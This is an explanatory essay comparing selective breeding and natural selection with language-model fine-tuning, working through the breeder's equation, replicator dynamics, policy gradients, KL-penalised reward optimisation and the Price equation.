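# Why gradient descent on shared parameters is not selection on heritable variation

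## How breeding works, how fine-tuning works, and why people compare them

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model, a program that predicts and produces text, after it has learned from a very large body of writing. Developers use it to turn a program that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, writes code or declines a request. Selective breeding is choosing which plants or animals will have offspring, so that later generations show more of a trait the breeder wants. People who write about artificial intelligence often explain fine-tuning as a kind of breeding. In their account, the model can already behave in many ways after the first stage of training, much as wolves vary in temper, and fine-tuning keeps the behaviours that earn reward and drops the rest.

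People use this comparison to predict how fine-tuned models will turn out. If fine-tuning only picks among behaviours that already exist, a developer could learn most of what a fine-tuned model will do by surveying the model before fine-tuning. The way dogs turned out would also be some evidence about a fine-tuned model's goals. The reliability of these predictions depends on how closely the two processes match.

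### What selection requires

Accounts of selection usually start with *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation). The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population changes.

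None of the listed conditions requires genes. Any correlation between parent and offspring will do, whether through chromosomes or culture, and Lewontin concluded that any entities in nature with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. One of his examples is a set of experiments in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA in a test tube and copying errors produced variants. In the presence of a chemical inhibitor, one variant doubled every 2.0 minutes while the original took 4.1, so the variant could take over the mixture. Lewontin held that the organic molecules of the early Earth could not undergo selection as long as they formed afresh each time, because without copying there was no heredity. So a neural network is not ruled out because it consists of numbers, but for selection to act on it, something in it has to function as reproduction.

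Philosophers have since corrected the list. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that fitness need not be heritable. If tall individuals leave more offspring this year and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproduction after that. He also does not require variation to be random. Selection can still act on variation that is biased towards useful traits, though it then explains less of the result. He sees no theoretical difference within biology between natural and artificial selection, so the same conditions apply to breeding.

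One of Godfrey-Smith's puzzle cases is relevant to fine-tuning. In it, individuals of type B die of disease faster than individuals of type A, and none of them reproduce. The proportions of the types change, but he largely agrees with those who deny that this is evolution by natural selection, of which culling is only a part.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders have a formula for how far one round of selection will move a trait:

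R = h²S

Here S, the selection differential, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the population they came from. R, the response, is the average of the offspring minus that same population average. The heritability h² is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from the summed effects of individual genes, which parents pass on reliably. If h² is 0.4 and the breeder picks parents averaging 10 units above the population mean, their offspring will average 0.4 × 10 = 4 units above it. The parents' other 6 units came from things they do not reliably pass on, such as good soil or a lucky combination of genes that breaks up at mating.

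The formula follows if the values of offspring, plotted against the average value of their two parents, lie around a straight line with slope h². Parents with average value z then have offspring that average μ + h²(z − μ), where μ is the population mean. Averaging over all the chosen parents gives μ + h²S, and subtracting μ leaves h²S. The formula can fail if the true relation is a curve. As the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* explains, two groups of parents with the same average but a different spread can then have offspring with different averages, so S alone is not enough to predict the offspring's average.

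The equation can be applied to a field experiment in Illinois, where breeders have selected maize for oil content since 1896. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* reports that the crop of 1897 averaged 4.78 percent oil, the 24 plants chosen for breeding averaged 5.2, and their offspring averaged 5.1. The response was therefore 0.32 and the selection differential 0.42, so the heritability was about 0.76. By 2004 the high-oil line had gone from 4.7 percent to 22.1 percent, well beyond the range of the plants the breeders began with. The low-oil line soon reached the lower limit of zero.

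Breeding can produce plants far outside anything the breeder has seen, because the breeder selects from a stock of alleles (alternative versions of a gene) rather than just from existing plants. No maize plant in 1896 had anything like 22 percent oil. Mating brings together in one plant favourable alleles that used to be in different plants, and a century also leaves time for some new alleles to arise.

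*Short-term Changes in the Mean* describes the response to one generation of selection as reasonably predictable in a wide variety of settings, but the response after many generations as much less so. Selection changes how common each allele is, which changes the heritable variation in the population, so the h² that the breeder measured at the start becomes out of date.

### Standing variation and new mutation

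Standing variation consists of the heritable differences already present in a population when selection begins. A new mutation is a heritable difference that arises later. Pennings (2007), in *Models of adaptation and speciation*, observes that breeders tend to assume the variation is always there and selection just changes its proportions, while molecular evolutionists tend to think a population often lacks variation for the trait in question until a new mutation supplies it.

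The source of the variation affects how fast a population adapts. Barrett and Schluter (2008), in *Adaptation from standing genetic variation*, note that alleles from standing variation are available as soon as conditions change, usually in more than one copy. They are also older, so selection may already have tested them in an earlier period or another part of the species' range. This earlier testing makes it more likely that an allele with a large effect is useful and that separate populations will arrive at the same solution.

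The threespine stickleback is a clear example of selection acting on existing variation. In the sea, this small fish has 32 to 36 bony plates along its body. Populations that colonised fresh water after the last Ice Age have 0 to 9, and the same gene accounts for the loss in every freshwater population that researchers sampled. The lakes are about 10,000 years old, but the low-plate allele is more than two million years old and still occurs at low frequency in the sea. A geneticist who surveyed the marine fish before they colonised the lakes could in principle have found the allele that later spread there.

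With new mutations, luck plays a much larger part. Pennings works through a population in which every individual leaves either no offspring or two. An ordinary individual has an even chance of each. A mutant with a 10 percent advantage has a 55 percent chance of leaving two. Let L be the probability that the mutant's line eventually dies out. Either the mutant leaves nothing, with probability 0.45, or it leaves two offspring and both of their lines die out, with probability 0.55 × L². So

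L = 0.45 + 0.55L²

and L comes to about 0.82. A mutant with a very large advantage, by biological standards, takes over the population only about 18 percent of the time. For a more realistic advantage of under 1 percent, the chance is below 2 percent. Several copies change the picture completely: if twenty copies of the first allele were present and their fates were independent, all of them would disappear only about 2 percent of the time.

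Hermisson and Pennings (2005), in *Soft sweeps*, calculated that adaptation is more likely to come from standing variation than from a new mutation when the advantage is weak, because a single copy of a weakly useful allele nearly always disappears. Standing variation is also the more likely source when the advantage and the mutation rate are both high, because the population then probably holds some copies already.

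The same trait can evolve from both standing variation, which is already present in a population, and new mutations. An allele that lets European adults digest milk also occurs in the Middle East and probably came from there with cattle herding, according to Barrett and Schluter, whereas three other alleles with the same effect in sub-Saharan Africa probably arose as new mutations. Biologists still disagree about how much each source contributes to adaptation in general. *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome* (2017) reports that most candidate cases of recent human adaptation look like selection on standing variation. *On the Unfounded Enthusiasm for Soft Selective Sweeps III* (2021) argues that the label "soft sweep", which geneticists use for such cases, covers a collection of models that may leave similar traces in the genome.

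### How fine-tuning works

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that turns a text into a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. A program draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Large models have billions or more, and most are shared parameters, which are used to compute the answers to many or all inputs.

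Training begins with pretraining, in which the network is trained to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue a legal brief, a forum quarrel or a page of computer code, but it has no consistent style. Given a question, it may answer it or continue with more questions, because some documents follow a question with an answer and others follow it with more questions.

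The adjustment itself works through a gradient. Developers first define a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on a batch of examples. The gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter were slightly larger. Gradient descent then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

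new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

and the cycle starts again with another batch.

Supervised fine-tuning applies this procedure to examples of good conduct. Someone writes or collects prompts with suitable answers, and each update raises the probability the model gives to those answers, token by token. Because the answers come from outside the model, it can learn from a good answer without first producing one itself.

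Preference training uses comparisons instead. People, or another model, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. In the classic version, developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then use its score as a reward for the language model. Other versions train the language model directly on the pairs.

When fine-tuning uses a reward, the standard method is the policy gradient. The model produces several responses to a prompt, and each response gets a score. The update then raises the log-probability of responses that scored above the average and lowers it for those that scored below, in proportion to the difference. Suppose four responses to a puzzle score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct response gets a multiplier of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Each adjustment is a change to the model's weights. A response that the model didn't produce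 gets no adjustment of its own.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to score each answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running tests on a piece of code. Each sampled attempt, called a rollout, may be one line or a long chain of reasoning and actions. Because checking takes little compute, developers can continue training for a very large number of attempts without anyone reading them.

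### Where the comparison comes from

The best-known biological argument about training is based on natural selection rather than breeding. In the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that rewarding an outward result does not guarantee that the trained system will come to care about that result. Their example is that natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet it produced people who use contraception.

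One reply is that breeding would be a fairer comparison than human evolution. A breeder decides where the animals live and which of them have young, much as a developer chooses the training texts, the tasks and the reward, whereas nobody chose the surroundings in which human ancestors evolved. People selected dogs for how they behave around humans, not for spreading their genes in every possible environment. By that standard the result looks fairly good, since many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression. This reply is about who sets the target and leaves open whether breeding and fine-tuning reach it by similar means. The reply itself includes several concessions on that question. A breeder has to wait for a useful variant to turn up, while gradient descent adjusts each weight on each batch. A dog's genome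 contains nothing like the concept of an ideal companion, which a language model can represent in detail. Fine-tuning also sometimes changes a model's general character abruptly, in a way that recent rewards do not normally change people.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare natural selection and gradient descent only narrowly, as processes that blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour fits. They think the most important known difference is how much each can learn. Natural selection had to fit all its results into a genome of 3 billion bases, around 750 megabytes, and could add only a handful of bits per generation, whereas gradient descent computes a separate correction for each of billions or trillions of parameters on every batch. On the other hand, they say, natural selection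 tries out whole alternative ways of building an organism, while gradient descent fills in the numbers in a fixed structure. They also advise care with biological analogies in general.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with defenders of the breeding comparison that gradient descent is much finer-grained than selection on genes, but they disagree about what this means for a model's goals. The defenders see it as grounds for hope, while Yudkowsky and Soares see it as a reason not to expect anything like human friendship or honesty. Because the same analogy is used to support both conclusions, its parts need a closer look.

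The everyday version of the comparison treats fine-tuning as selection on standing variation, where the variation is the base model's existing range of behaviours. If that is right, fine-tuning should resemble the stickleback case, where the winning variant already existed and could have been found before selection began. If training also creates behaviours that the base model lacked, a survey of the base model will miss some that matter, just as a survey of early African herders would have missed milk-digesting alleles that had not yet arisen.

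To tell these cases apart, we first have to identify what plays each biological role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators, which are copied, from interactors, which interact with their environment as wholes and so cause some replicators to be copied more than others. When people breed wolves, the genes are the replicators and the wolves are the interactors. In fine-tuning, the reward is applied to a sampled response, but what carries over to the next step is a set of weights, and an ordinary training run has only one current set at any time. The changes from all the responses in a batch are added together in that set, and the next batch starts from the result. We therefore need to ask what the individuals in a neural network are, what they inherit and from what, and where new variants come from.

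## The special case in which reinforcement learning is exactly selection among responses

One way to assign the biological roles is to read fine-tuning as selection among responses. Each possible response to a prompt is a type of individual, its probability is the frequency of that type in a population, and a batch of samples is a generation. Responses that score well become more common in the next batch, and inheritance is perfect because a response that comes up again is the same string of text.

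For one simplified kind of model, reinforcement learning is exactly selection among responses. The idea is older than today's language models. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) credits Börgers and Sarin, and Sato and Crutchfield, with showing that the equations biologists use for evolving populations also describe agents that learn by trial and error.

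### A model with one number for each response

Take a single prompt, "What is 17 × 24?", and a model that stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for every response it could give. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(y′))

Here π(y) is the probability of response y, θ(y) is its logit, and the sum runs over all the responses. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels. Theorists call this model tabular because it is a table with one entry per response. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses this kind of model to analyse RLVR, on the grounds that guarantees for practical models are very hard to prove.

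The biological side of the comparison is the replicator equation. In the version for separate generations, which appears in Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, each type's frequency changes as follows:

new frequency = old frequency × fitness / average fitness

A type with twice the average fitness doubles its share. A type at zero frequency stays there whatever its fitness, because the equation has no mutation term. In the continuous-time version, the logarithm of a type's frequency grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness.

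To see how reinforcement learning changes the table, let r(y) be the reward for response y and let r̄ be the average reward under the current probabilities. The difference, A(y) = r(y) − r̄, is the response's advantage. If θ(y) rises slightly, π(y) rises at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)), and the probability of every other response y′ falls at the rate π(y)π(y′). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the effect on the average reward:

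π(y)r(y) − π(y) Σ π(y′)r(y′) = π(y)(r(y) − r̄) = π(y)A(y)

This is the ordinary policy gradient for the table. Each logit moves in proportion to the response's advantage and also to its current probability.

The natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade introduced in 2001, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities of responses. Adding 1 to the logit of a very rare response hardly changes what the model produces, while adding 1 to the logit of a response with probability 0.5 changes it a great deal. The ordinary gradient treats these as steps of equal length. The natural gradient accounts for the difference by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix.

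For the table, the Fisher matrix turns any list of logit changes d(y) into π(y)(d(y) − d̄), where d̄ is the average of d weighted by the probabilities. The natural gradient is the list d that the matrix turns into the ordinary gradient, π(y)A(y). Advantages always average to zero, so d(y) = A(y) works. A natural gradient step of size η therefore adds ηA(y) to each logit, and the softmax gives

π_new(y) = π_old(y) × exp(ηA(y)) / Σ π_old(y′) exp(ηA(y′))

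This is a replicator update in which the fitness of a response is exp(ηA(y)). The average reward r̄ appears in every term and cancels, so using exp(ηr(y)) gives the same update. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves the same formula for sequential decision tasks and notes that it is identical to multiplicative weights, a classical rule for learning from repeated choices. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, state the equivalence with the replicator equation for the single-table case. Barua and Khodadadian (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*, note that any step of finite size "preserves the support of the current policy", so a response with probability zero stays at zero, as a missing type stays missing in biology.

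The equality is less impressive than it can sound. Frank (2017), in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, defines the relative fitness of a type as its new frequency divided by its old one, so any change in the frequencies of existing responses counts as selection. The natural gradient result is stronger because the reward alone determines fitness. The frequencies of two responses with the same reward must change by the same factor, however rare one of them is, and a training method can fail to meet that condition.

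### The ordinary policy gradient favours common responses

The ordinary policy gradient does not meet this condition, even in the table. Suppose the base model gives four responses to the multiplication prompt with the probabilities below, and a program rewards any correct answer, including one in words. The average reward is 0.01. The last two columns give the change in each logit for a step size of 1.

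| Response | Base probability | Reward | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "398" | 0.90 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.009 |
| "418" | 0.09 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.0009 |
| "408" | 0.01 | 1 | +0.99 | +0.0099 |
| "four hundred and eight" | 0 | 1 | no effect | no effect |

The logit of the correct answer, "408", rises a hundred times more slowly under the ordinary gradient than under the natural one, because that answer has a probability of one in a hundred. The natural gradient lowers the logits of the two wrong answers at the same rate, so their probabilities stay in the ratio of ten to one. Under the ordinary gradient, the logit of the more common wrong answer falls ten times faster than that of the other.

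The delay comes from sampling. The model produces "408" about once in a hundred attempts, so that answer's logit gets a direct push upwards about that often. Each push would have to be a hundred times larger to keep pace with selection. Neural replicator dynamics, Hennes and colleagues' method, in effect makes this correction. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that the correction cancels out of the ordinary update but stays in the neural replicator dynamics update, which makes that update more variable. A rare bacterium doesn't have this problem because it divides at its own rate. A strain with a 10 percent advantage has that advantage whether it makes up half the population or a millionth of it.

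Hennes and colleagues show the practical disadvantage of the ordinary gradient with a coin-matching game. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, a learner that uses the ordinary gradient has made tails so improbable that the logit for tails recovers slowly. When the researchers added a third option that always lost, this learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of a learner that used the replicator rule stayed constant.

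The ordinary policy gradient can also be written as a replicator equation, but the fitness of a response is then π(y)A(y), its advantage multiplied by its own frequency. This is like a breeder allowing a good plant more offspring if its type is already common. In some cases a correct response becomes less likely. Suppose a different model answers "408" with probability 0.80, "four hundred and eight" with probability 0.01 and "398" with probability 0.19. The average reward is 0.81, so the two correct answers both have an advantage of 0.19. Their logits rise by 0.152 and 0.0019. Because probabilities must add up to one, a response becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average change, about 0.092 here. The answer in words therefore becomes less likely, although the checker gives it the same score as the answer in digits. Under the replicator update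 with the reward as fitness, the probabilities of both would have grown by the same factor.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this is a general tendency. It considers a mixture of fixed ways of responding, in which a softmax sets how often each is used, and proves that ordinary gradient ascent eventually removes all but the best-scoring ones. If several tie for best, the ratio of the more common to the less common among them keeps growing.

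Language models in training show a similar pattern. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (2026) sampled 64 responses per problem from a base model, then trained the model for 300 steps with GRPO, a policy gradient method that scores each response relative to the others in its group. The two most probable responses to a problem became about 1.6 times as likely, while other fully correct responses fell to about 0.3 times their original probability. Selection on correctness alone would increase the probability of every correct response to a problem by the same factor. The table model with an ordinary gradient predicts the direction of these changes, but it can't show how much of the effect comes from the gradient rule and how much from the shared weights of a real network.

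### Reward with a penalty for leaving the base model

If nothing limits the training, the best policy for the table is to put all the probability on the highest-scoring response, or to divide it among several that tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and observe that it would happen even with a perfect reward. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

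KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π₀ is the base model. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Training then aims to maximise

J = Σ π(y)r(y) − β KL(π, π₀)

with β setting the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, rearrange the formula for π* to get r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and put that into J. The terms with π₀ cancel and leave

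J = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

Since β log Z doesn't depend on π, J is largest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof.

The solution has the same form as the replicator update, with the base model as the starting population and exp(r(y)/β) as the fitness. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) explains that the forms match because each natural gradient step solves a problem of the same kind, maximising η times the expected value minus the KL divergence from the previous policy. For a single prompt with fixed rewards, one natural gradient step of size 1/β from the base model gives exactly π*. Ten steps of a tenth that size give the same result, because the exponents add.

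For the multiplication prompt with β = 0.25, a correct answer has a fitness of exp(1/0.25) = exp(4), or about 54.6, and a wrong one has a fitness of 1. Multiplying the base probabilities 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 and 0 by these fitnesses gives weights of 0.90, 0.09, 0.546 and 0, which add up to 1.536. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.59, 0.06, 0.36 and 0. The correct answer "408" rises from 1 percent to 36 percent, and the two wrong answers stay in a ten-to-one ratio. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, "408" would reach more than 99 percent. In both cases "four hundred and eight" stays at zero, although it gets the same reward as "408".

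*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) notes that a softmax never produces a zero, because the exponential of any finite logit is positive. For a language model, "absent" therefore means too rare to appear in any sample the developers could realistically draw. If the base model gave "four hundred and eight" a probability of one in a billion, the optimum at β = 0.25 would raise it to about one in 28 million. "408" would remain ten million times more likely than the same answer in words, as in the base model.

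Korbak and colleagues describe the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the base model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence. This agrees with the evolutionary reading, since Harper shows that Bayes' rule is formally a special case of the discrete replicator equation. Prior probabilities correspond to the old frequencies, and the likelihood of the evidence corresponds to fitness. However, *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) reports that the replicator equation can no longer be written as a Bayesian update once mutation is added. Both descriptions of the optimum therefore depend on training only reweighting responses that the base model can already produce.

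The optimum also differs from what real training produces. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out that nothing in the formula changes the ratios among correct responses, yet models become less diverse after RLVR. Since the penalised objective doesn't favour this loss of diversity, the loss is evidence about the path training takes.

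### Best-of-n sampling and training on filtered samples

Some methods discard the worse responses instead of using a policy gradient. The equivalent in breeding is truncation selection, in which the breeder breeds only from individuals above a cut-off, as the Illinois breeders did with their high-oil maize.

The simplest version is filtering, also called rejection sampling. If a response is unacceptable, the program discards it and draws another. Acceptable responses keep their relative proportions and the rest disappear. Filtering the answers to the multiplication prompt for correctness raises "408" from 1 percent to 100 percent in a single round. For rewards of 0 and 1, the KL-penalised optimum approaches the filtered distribution as β shrinks to zero.

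In best-of-n sampling, the model produces n responses and a program or a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This is truncation selection that keeps one response in every n. Each answer to the multiplication prompt has a 1 percent chance of being correct, so the chance that at least one of n answers is correct is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 47 percent for n = 64. The scorer can pick a response only if it is among the n samples, so the chance of picking it is at most n times its base probability. With n = 64, a response with a base probability of one in a billion has at most a 64 in a billion chance of being picked.

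Best-of-n sampling alone does not change the model's weights, so the same model answers the next prompt. As in Godfrey-Smith's case of the diseased population, there is culling, but nothing passes to a later generation.

Training on filtered samples adds the missing inheritance. The developers draw many responses, discard those that fail a check, and fine-tune the model on the survivors, perhaps repeating the cycle several times. In the table model, this cycle is pure selection. Fine-tuning the table until it fits the survivors as well as possible sets each response's probability to its share among them, which copies the survivors exactly into the next generation. The average reward was 0.01 in the original population and is 1 among the survivors, so the selection differential in the breeder's equation is 0.99. The next generation also averages 1, so the response to selection is 0.99 and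 the heritability is exactly 1, compared with about 0.76 for the oil content of the Illinois maize. Chance can eliminate a rare response, since 64 samples will contain no "408" about half the time, but biological populations also lose rare types by chance.

Drawing responses from a neural network and discarding the failures is still pure selection, but fitting the network to the survivors is not. Fine-tuning on "408" changes weights that also help to compute other answers. It may raise the probability of "17 × 24 = 408", a response that might not have been among the survivors, or alter the model's answer to a different multiplication. The next batch then depends on how the network generalises from the survivors, which the filter does not control. Two networks with the same response probabilities and the same survivors could therefore produce different next batches.

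### Which assumptions a neural network breaks

Reinforcement learning is equivalent to selection among responses under three assumptions: the optimisation is exact, training on one prompt has no effect on others, and the model has a separate entry for each response.

Exact optimisation means that each update takes account of every possible response and that, with a KL penalty, training reaches the optimum. Real training uses a limited number of samples and usually stops earlier. Korbak and colleagues add that the optimum may be a distribution that no setting of the network's weights can represent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that stopping after the model has moved a certain KL distance often gives much the same result in practice as an explicit penalty, though its authors doubt that the exact theorem covers this case. Neural network training therefore doesn't meet the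 assumption of exact optimisation, but this is only a weak objection to the comparison with breeding, because the replicator equation also leaves out chance and biologists still use it to approximate finite populations.

In a table, prompts are independent because each has its own row of logits. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* shows that under the natural gradient, how fast a row moves doesn't depend on how often its prompt comes up. The ordinary gradient moves the rows of rare prompts more slowly. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so the prompts are no longer independent.

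The derivation depends most on the assumption of one entry per response. The proof by Hennes and colleagues requires each parameter to move one logit and no others, which is impossible in any practical language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, while the largest models have trillions of parameters, or around 10¹². Responses have to share parameters, so rewarding one changes the probabilities of others, including some that the model has never produced in training. Even with a natural gradient for the whole network, the weights couldn't move one response at a time, and computing that gradient would be very demanding. The method of Hennes and colleagues avoids this computation by applying the natural correction only at the final softmax and using ordinary gradients in the rest of the network, where responses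 share parameters.

A network can still behave as if it were selecting among units larger than a response. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* describes RLVR as a choice among reasoning patterns, and reports that each pattern's success rate often stayed stable during training while the model's choice among them shifted. Barzdukas and colleagues constructed a clearer case. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on transcripts from two invented characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt was labeled A and refused when it was labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time. They then applied reinforcement learning only to prompts labeled A, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on those prompts rose from 40 to 63 percent.

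This is close to selection on standing variation, since the researchers had put both characters into the model before the reinforcement learning began. But a whole policy spread, including Alice's refusals on prompts that this stage of training never used. Accuracy on questions with label B fell from 40 percent to zero, although the questions were the same apart from the label. If the policy had been a table with a separate row for each prompt, accuracy would have stayed at 40 percent.

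## Whether gradient descent is selection among weight settings

The drop in accuracy on label B would be impossible in a population of independent responses, but breeders see similar effects. One gene often affects several traits, so breeding for one trait changes others too. The comparison with breeding might therefore hold if each individual is a whole model, meaning one complete setting of the network's weights. The list of weights is then its genome, and its fitness depends on how well the network scores.

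Gradient descent can be read as selection among weight settings, and this reading is the basis of the most serious objection to the claim that gradient descent on shared parameters is not selection on heritable variation. Several theorists have argued that, under certain conditions, a population of mutating, competing weight settings would move through the space of possible weights as gradient descent does.

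### From the Price equation to a formula for learning

In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates the effect of selection on a population's average from every other source of change. Let q be a variant's share of the population and θ its value for some trait, which could be one weight in a network. After selection the share is q′ = wq, where w is the variant's relative fitness, and the copies may differ from the original by Δθ. The average therefore changes by

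Δθ̄ = Σ q′(θ + Δθ) − Σ qθ = Σ (q′ − q)θ + Σ q′Δθ

Because relative fitness averages 1, the sum of (q′ − q)θ equals the covariance of fitness and the trait. The remaining sum is the average of wΔθ, which gives the Price equation:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

The covariance is positive when variants with higher values leave more copies. The other term includes all the changes between parents and offspring. In the Illinois maize of 1897, the chosen plants averaged 0.42 percentage points more oil than the whole crop, so the covariance is 0.42. Their offspring averaged 0.10 points less than they did, so the other term is −0.10. The two terms add up to the response of 0.32. The equation holds for any population because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average.

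Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, turns this equation into a general formula for learning. He starts by plotting each variant's fitness against its trait and fitting a straight line through the points. The covariance then equals the slope of the line times the variance of the trait. With many traits, the slopes form a list f, the variances and covariances form a matrix M, and the product Mf gives the change that selection makes in each average. Frank writes b for the other term of the Price equation and adds random noise ξ that averages zero:

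Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

He calls f the force, M the metric and b the bias. Suppose three equally common weight settings give one weight the values 1, 2 and 3, and their relative fitnesses are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The slope is 0.5 and the variance is 2/3, so selection moves the average by 1/3, from 2 to about 2.33. If the values were 1.5, 2 and 2.5 and the slope stayed the same, the variance and the movement would both be a quarter as large. The variance has the same effect here as the step size in gradient descent.

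Frank then lets the variants bunch more closely around their average, so the slope of the fitted line approaches the gradient of fitness at a single point, and he applies the formula to a single list of weights. In ordinary gradient descent, f is the gradient (with its sign reversed, because training lowers a loss while selection raises fitness) and M is just the step size. Adam, an optimizer widely used for language models, adapts the step size for each weight and adds momentum, meaning that it continues partly in the direction of earlier steps. In Frank's formula, the adaptive step sizes belong to M and the momentum to b.

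However, the population's variance shrinks to zero as the variants bunch together, so something has to replace it. In gradient descent, the replacement is a step size that the developers choose. If one applies the Price equation literally to a single network in training, the only variant has a share of 1 before and after the update, so the covariance is zero. The whole update falls under E(wΔθ), the term for changes between parent and offspring. On this accounting, a gradient step is mutation rather than selection, although the mutation is directed toward lower loss.

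Frank argues in his defence that M, f, b and ξ are all one needs to calculate the change, wherever they come from. This is enough to show that the two processes have the same mathematical form, and he describes the law, as first derived, as simply a notational partition of change. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls the law "taxonomic rather than generative". It classifies the parts of an algorithm, but a biologist can't learn from it which fitness function, mode of reproduction or pattern of deaths would implement that algorithm, or whether any would. Grimmer also complains that Frank adds the noise to complete the formula instead of deriving it from genetic drift, the random change that arises because chance affects which individuals are sampled.

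### A population that climbs the gradient

Grimmer's own argument begins with an asexual population in which each genome is a list of real numbers, like a network's weights. An individual's fitness depends only on its own genome and the environment, not on how common its type is. Each offspring inherits its parent's numbers plus random noise, which has variance μ² for every number and no bias towards useful changes.

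The gradient then appears in a few lines. Consider a group within the population whose values for one weight x follow a bell curve with mean m and variance V. If the curve is narrow, the logarithm of fitness is nearly a straight line across it, with some slope s, so fitness is proportional to exp(s(x − m)). Multiplying the bell curve by fitness gives the distribution after selection:

exp(−(x − m)²/2V) × exp(s(x − m)) ∝ exp(−(x − m − Vs)²/2V)

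The result is the same bell curve, moved by Vs. In other words,

new mean = old mean + V × (slope of log fitness)

This is gradient descent, with the variance as the step size and the negative log fitness as the loss. Mutation then increases the variance to V + μ².

The widening causes a difficulty. A lineage that starts from one individual has no variance, so selection can't move it in the first generation. The variance is then μ², 2μ², 3μ² and so on, which makes each step larger than the last until the curve is too wide for the approximation. Grimmer's solution is to follow only part of the lineage. One can divide a bell curve into many narrower bell curves with scattered centres. If each has a variance smaller by W, the centres themselves have variance W. Picking one of these groups at random therefore reduces the variance by W and moves the mean by a random amount with variance W. To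 get from the current variance V_g to a chosen next variance V_{g+1}, the noise must satisfy

W = μ² − (V_{g+1} − V_g)

Grimmer proves that gradient descent with this noise faithfully simulates one line of descent in such a population. If the step size is constant, the noise has variance μ². If μ² is 0.0001 and the step size falls from 0.0010 to 0.0009, the variance rises to 0.0002. Since variance can't be negative, the step size can't grow by more than μ² per generation, which limits how quickly developers could raise it at the start of training.

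The proof also requires the log fitness to be close to a quadratic curve over several standard deviations of the group, and the variance to be small compared with the inverse of its curvature. This can be very restrictive. Grimmer tried the method on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a narrow curved ridge. The curvature at the starting point was about 3,400, which limited the variance to about 0.000003, but the mutation variance was 0.0001. Selection had almost no effect, and the simulated lineage mostly wandered at random.

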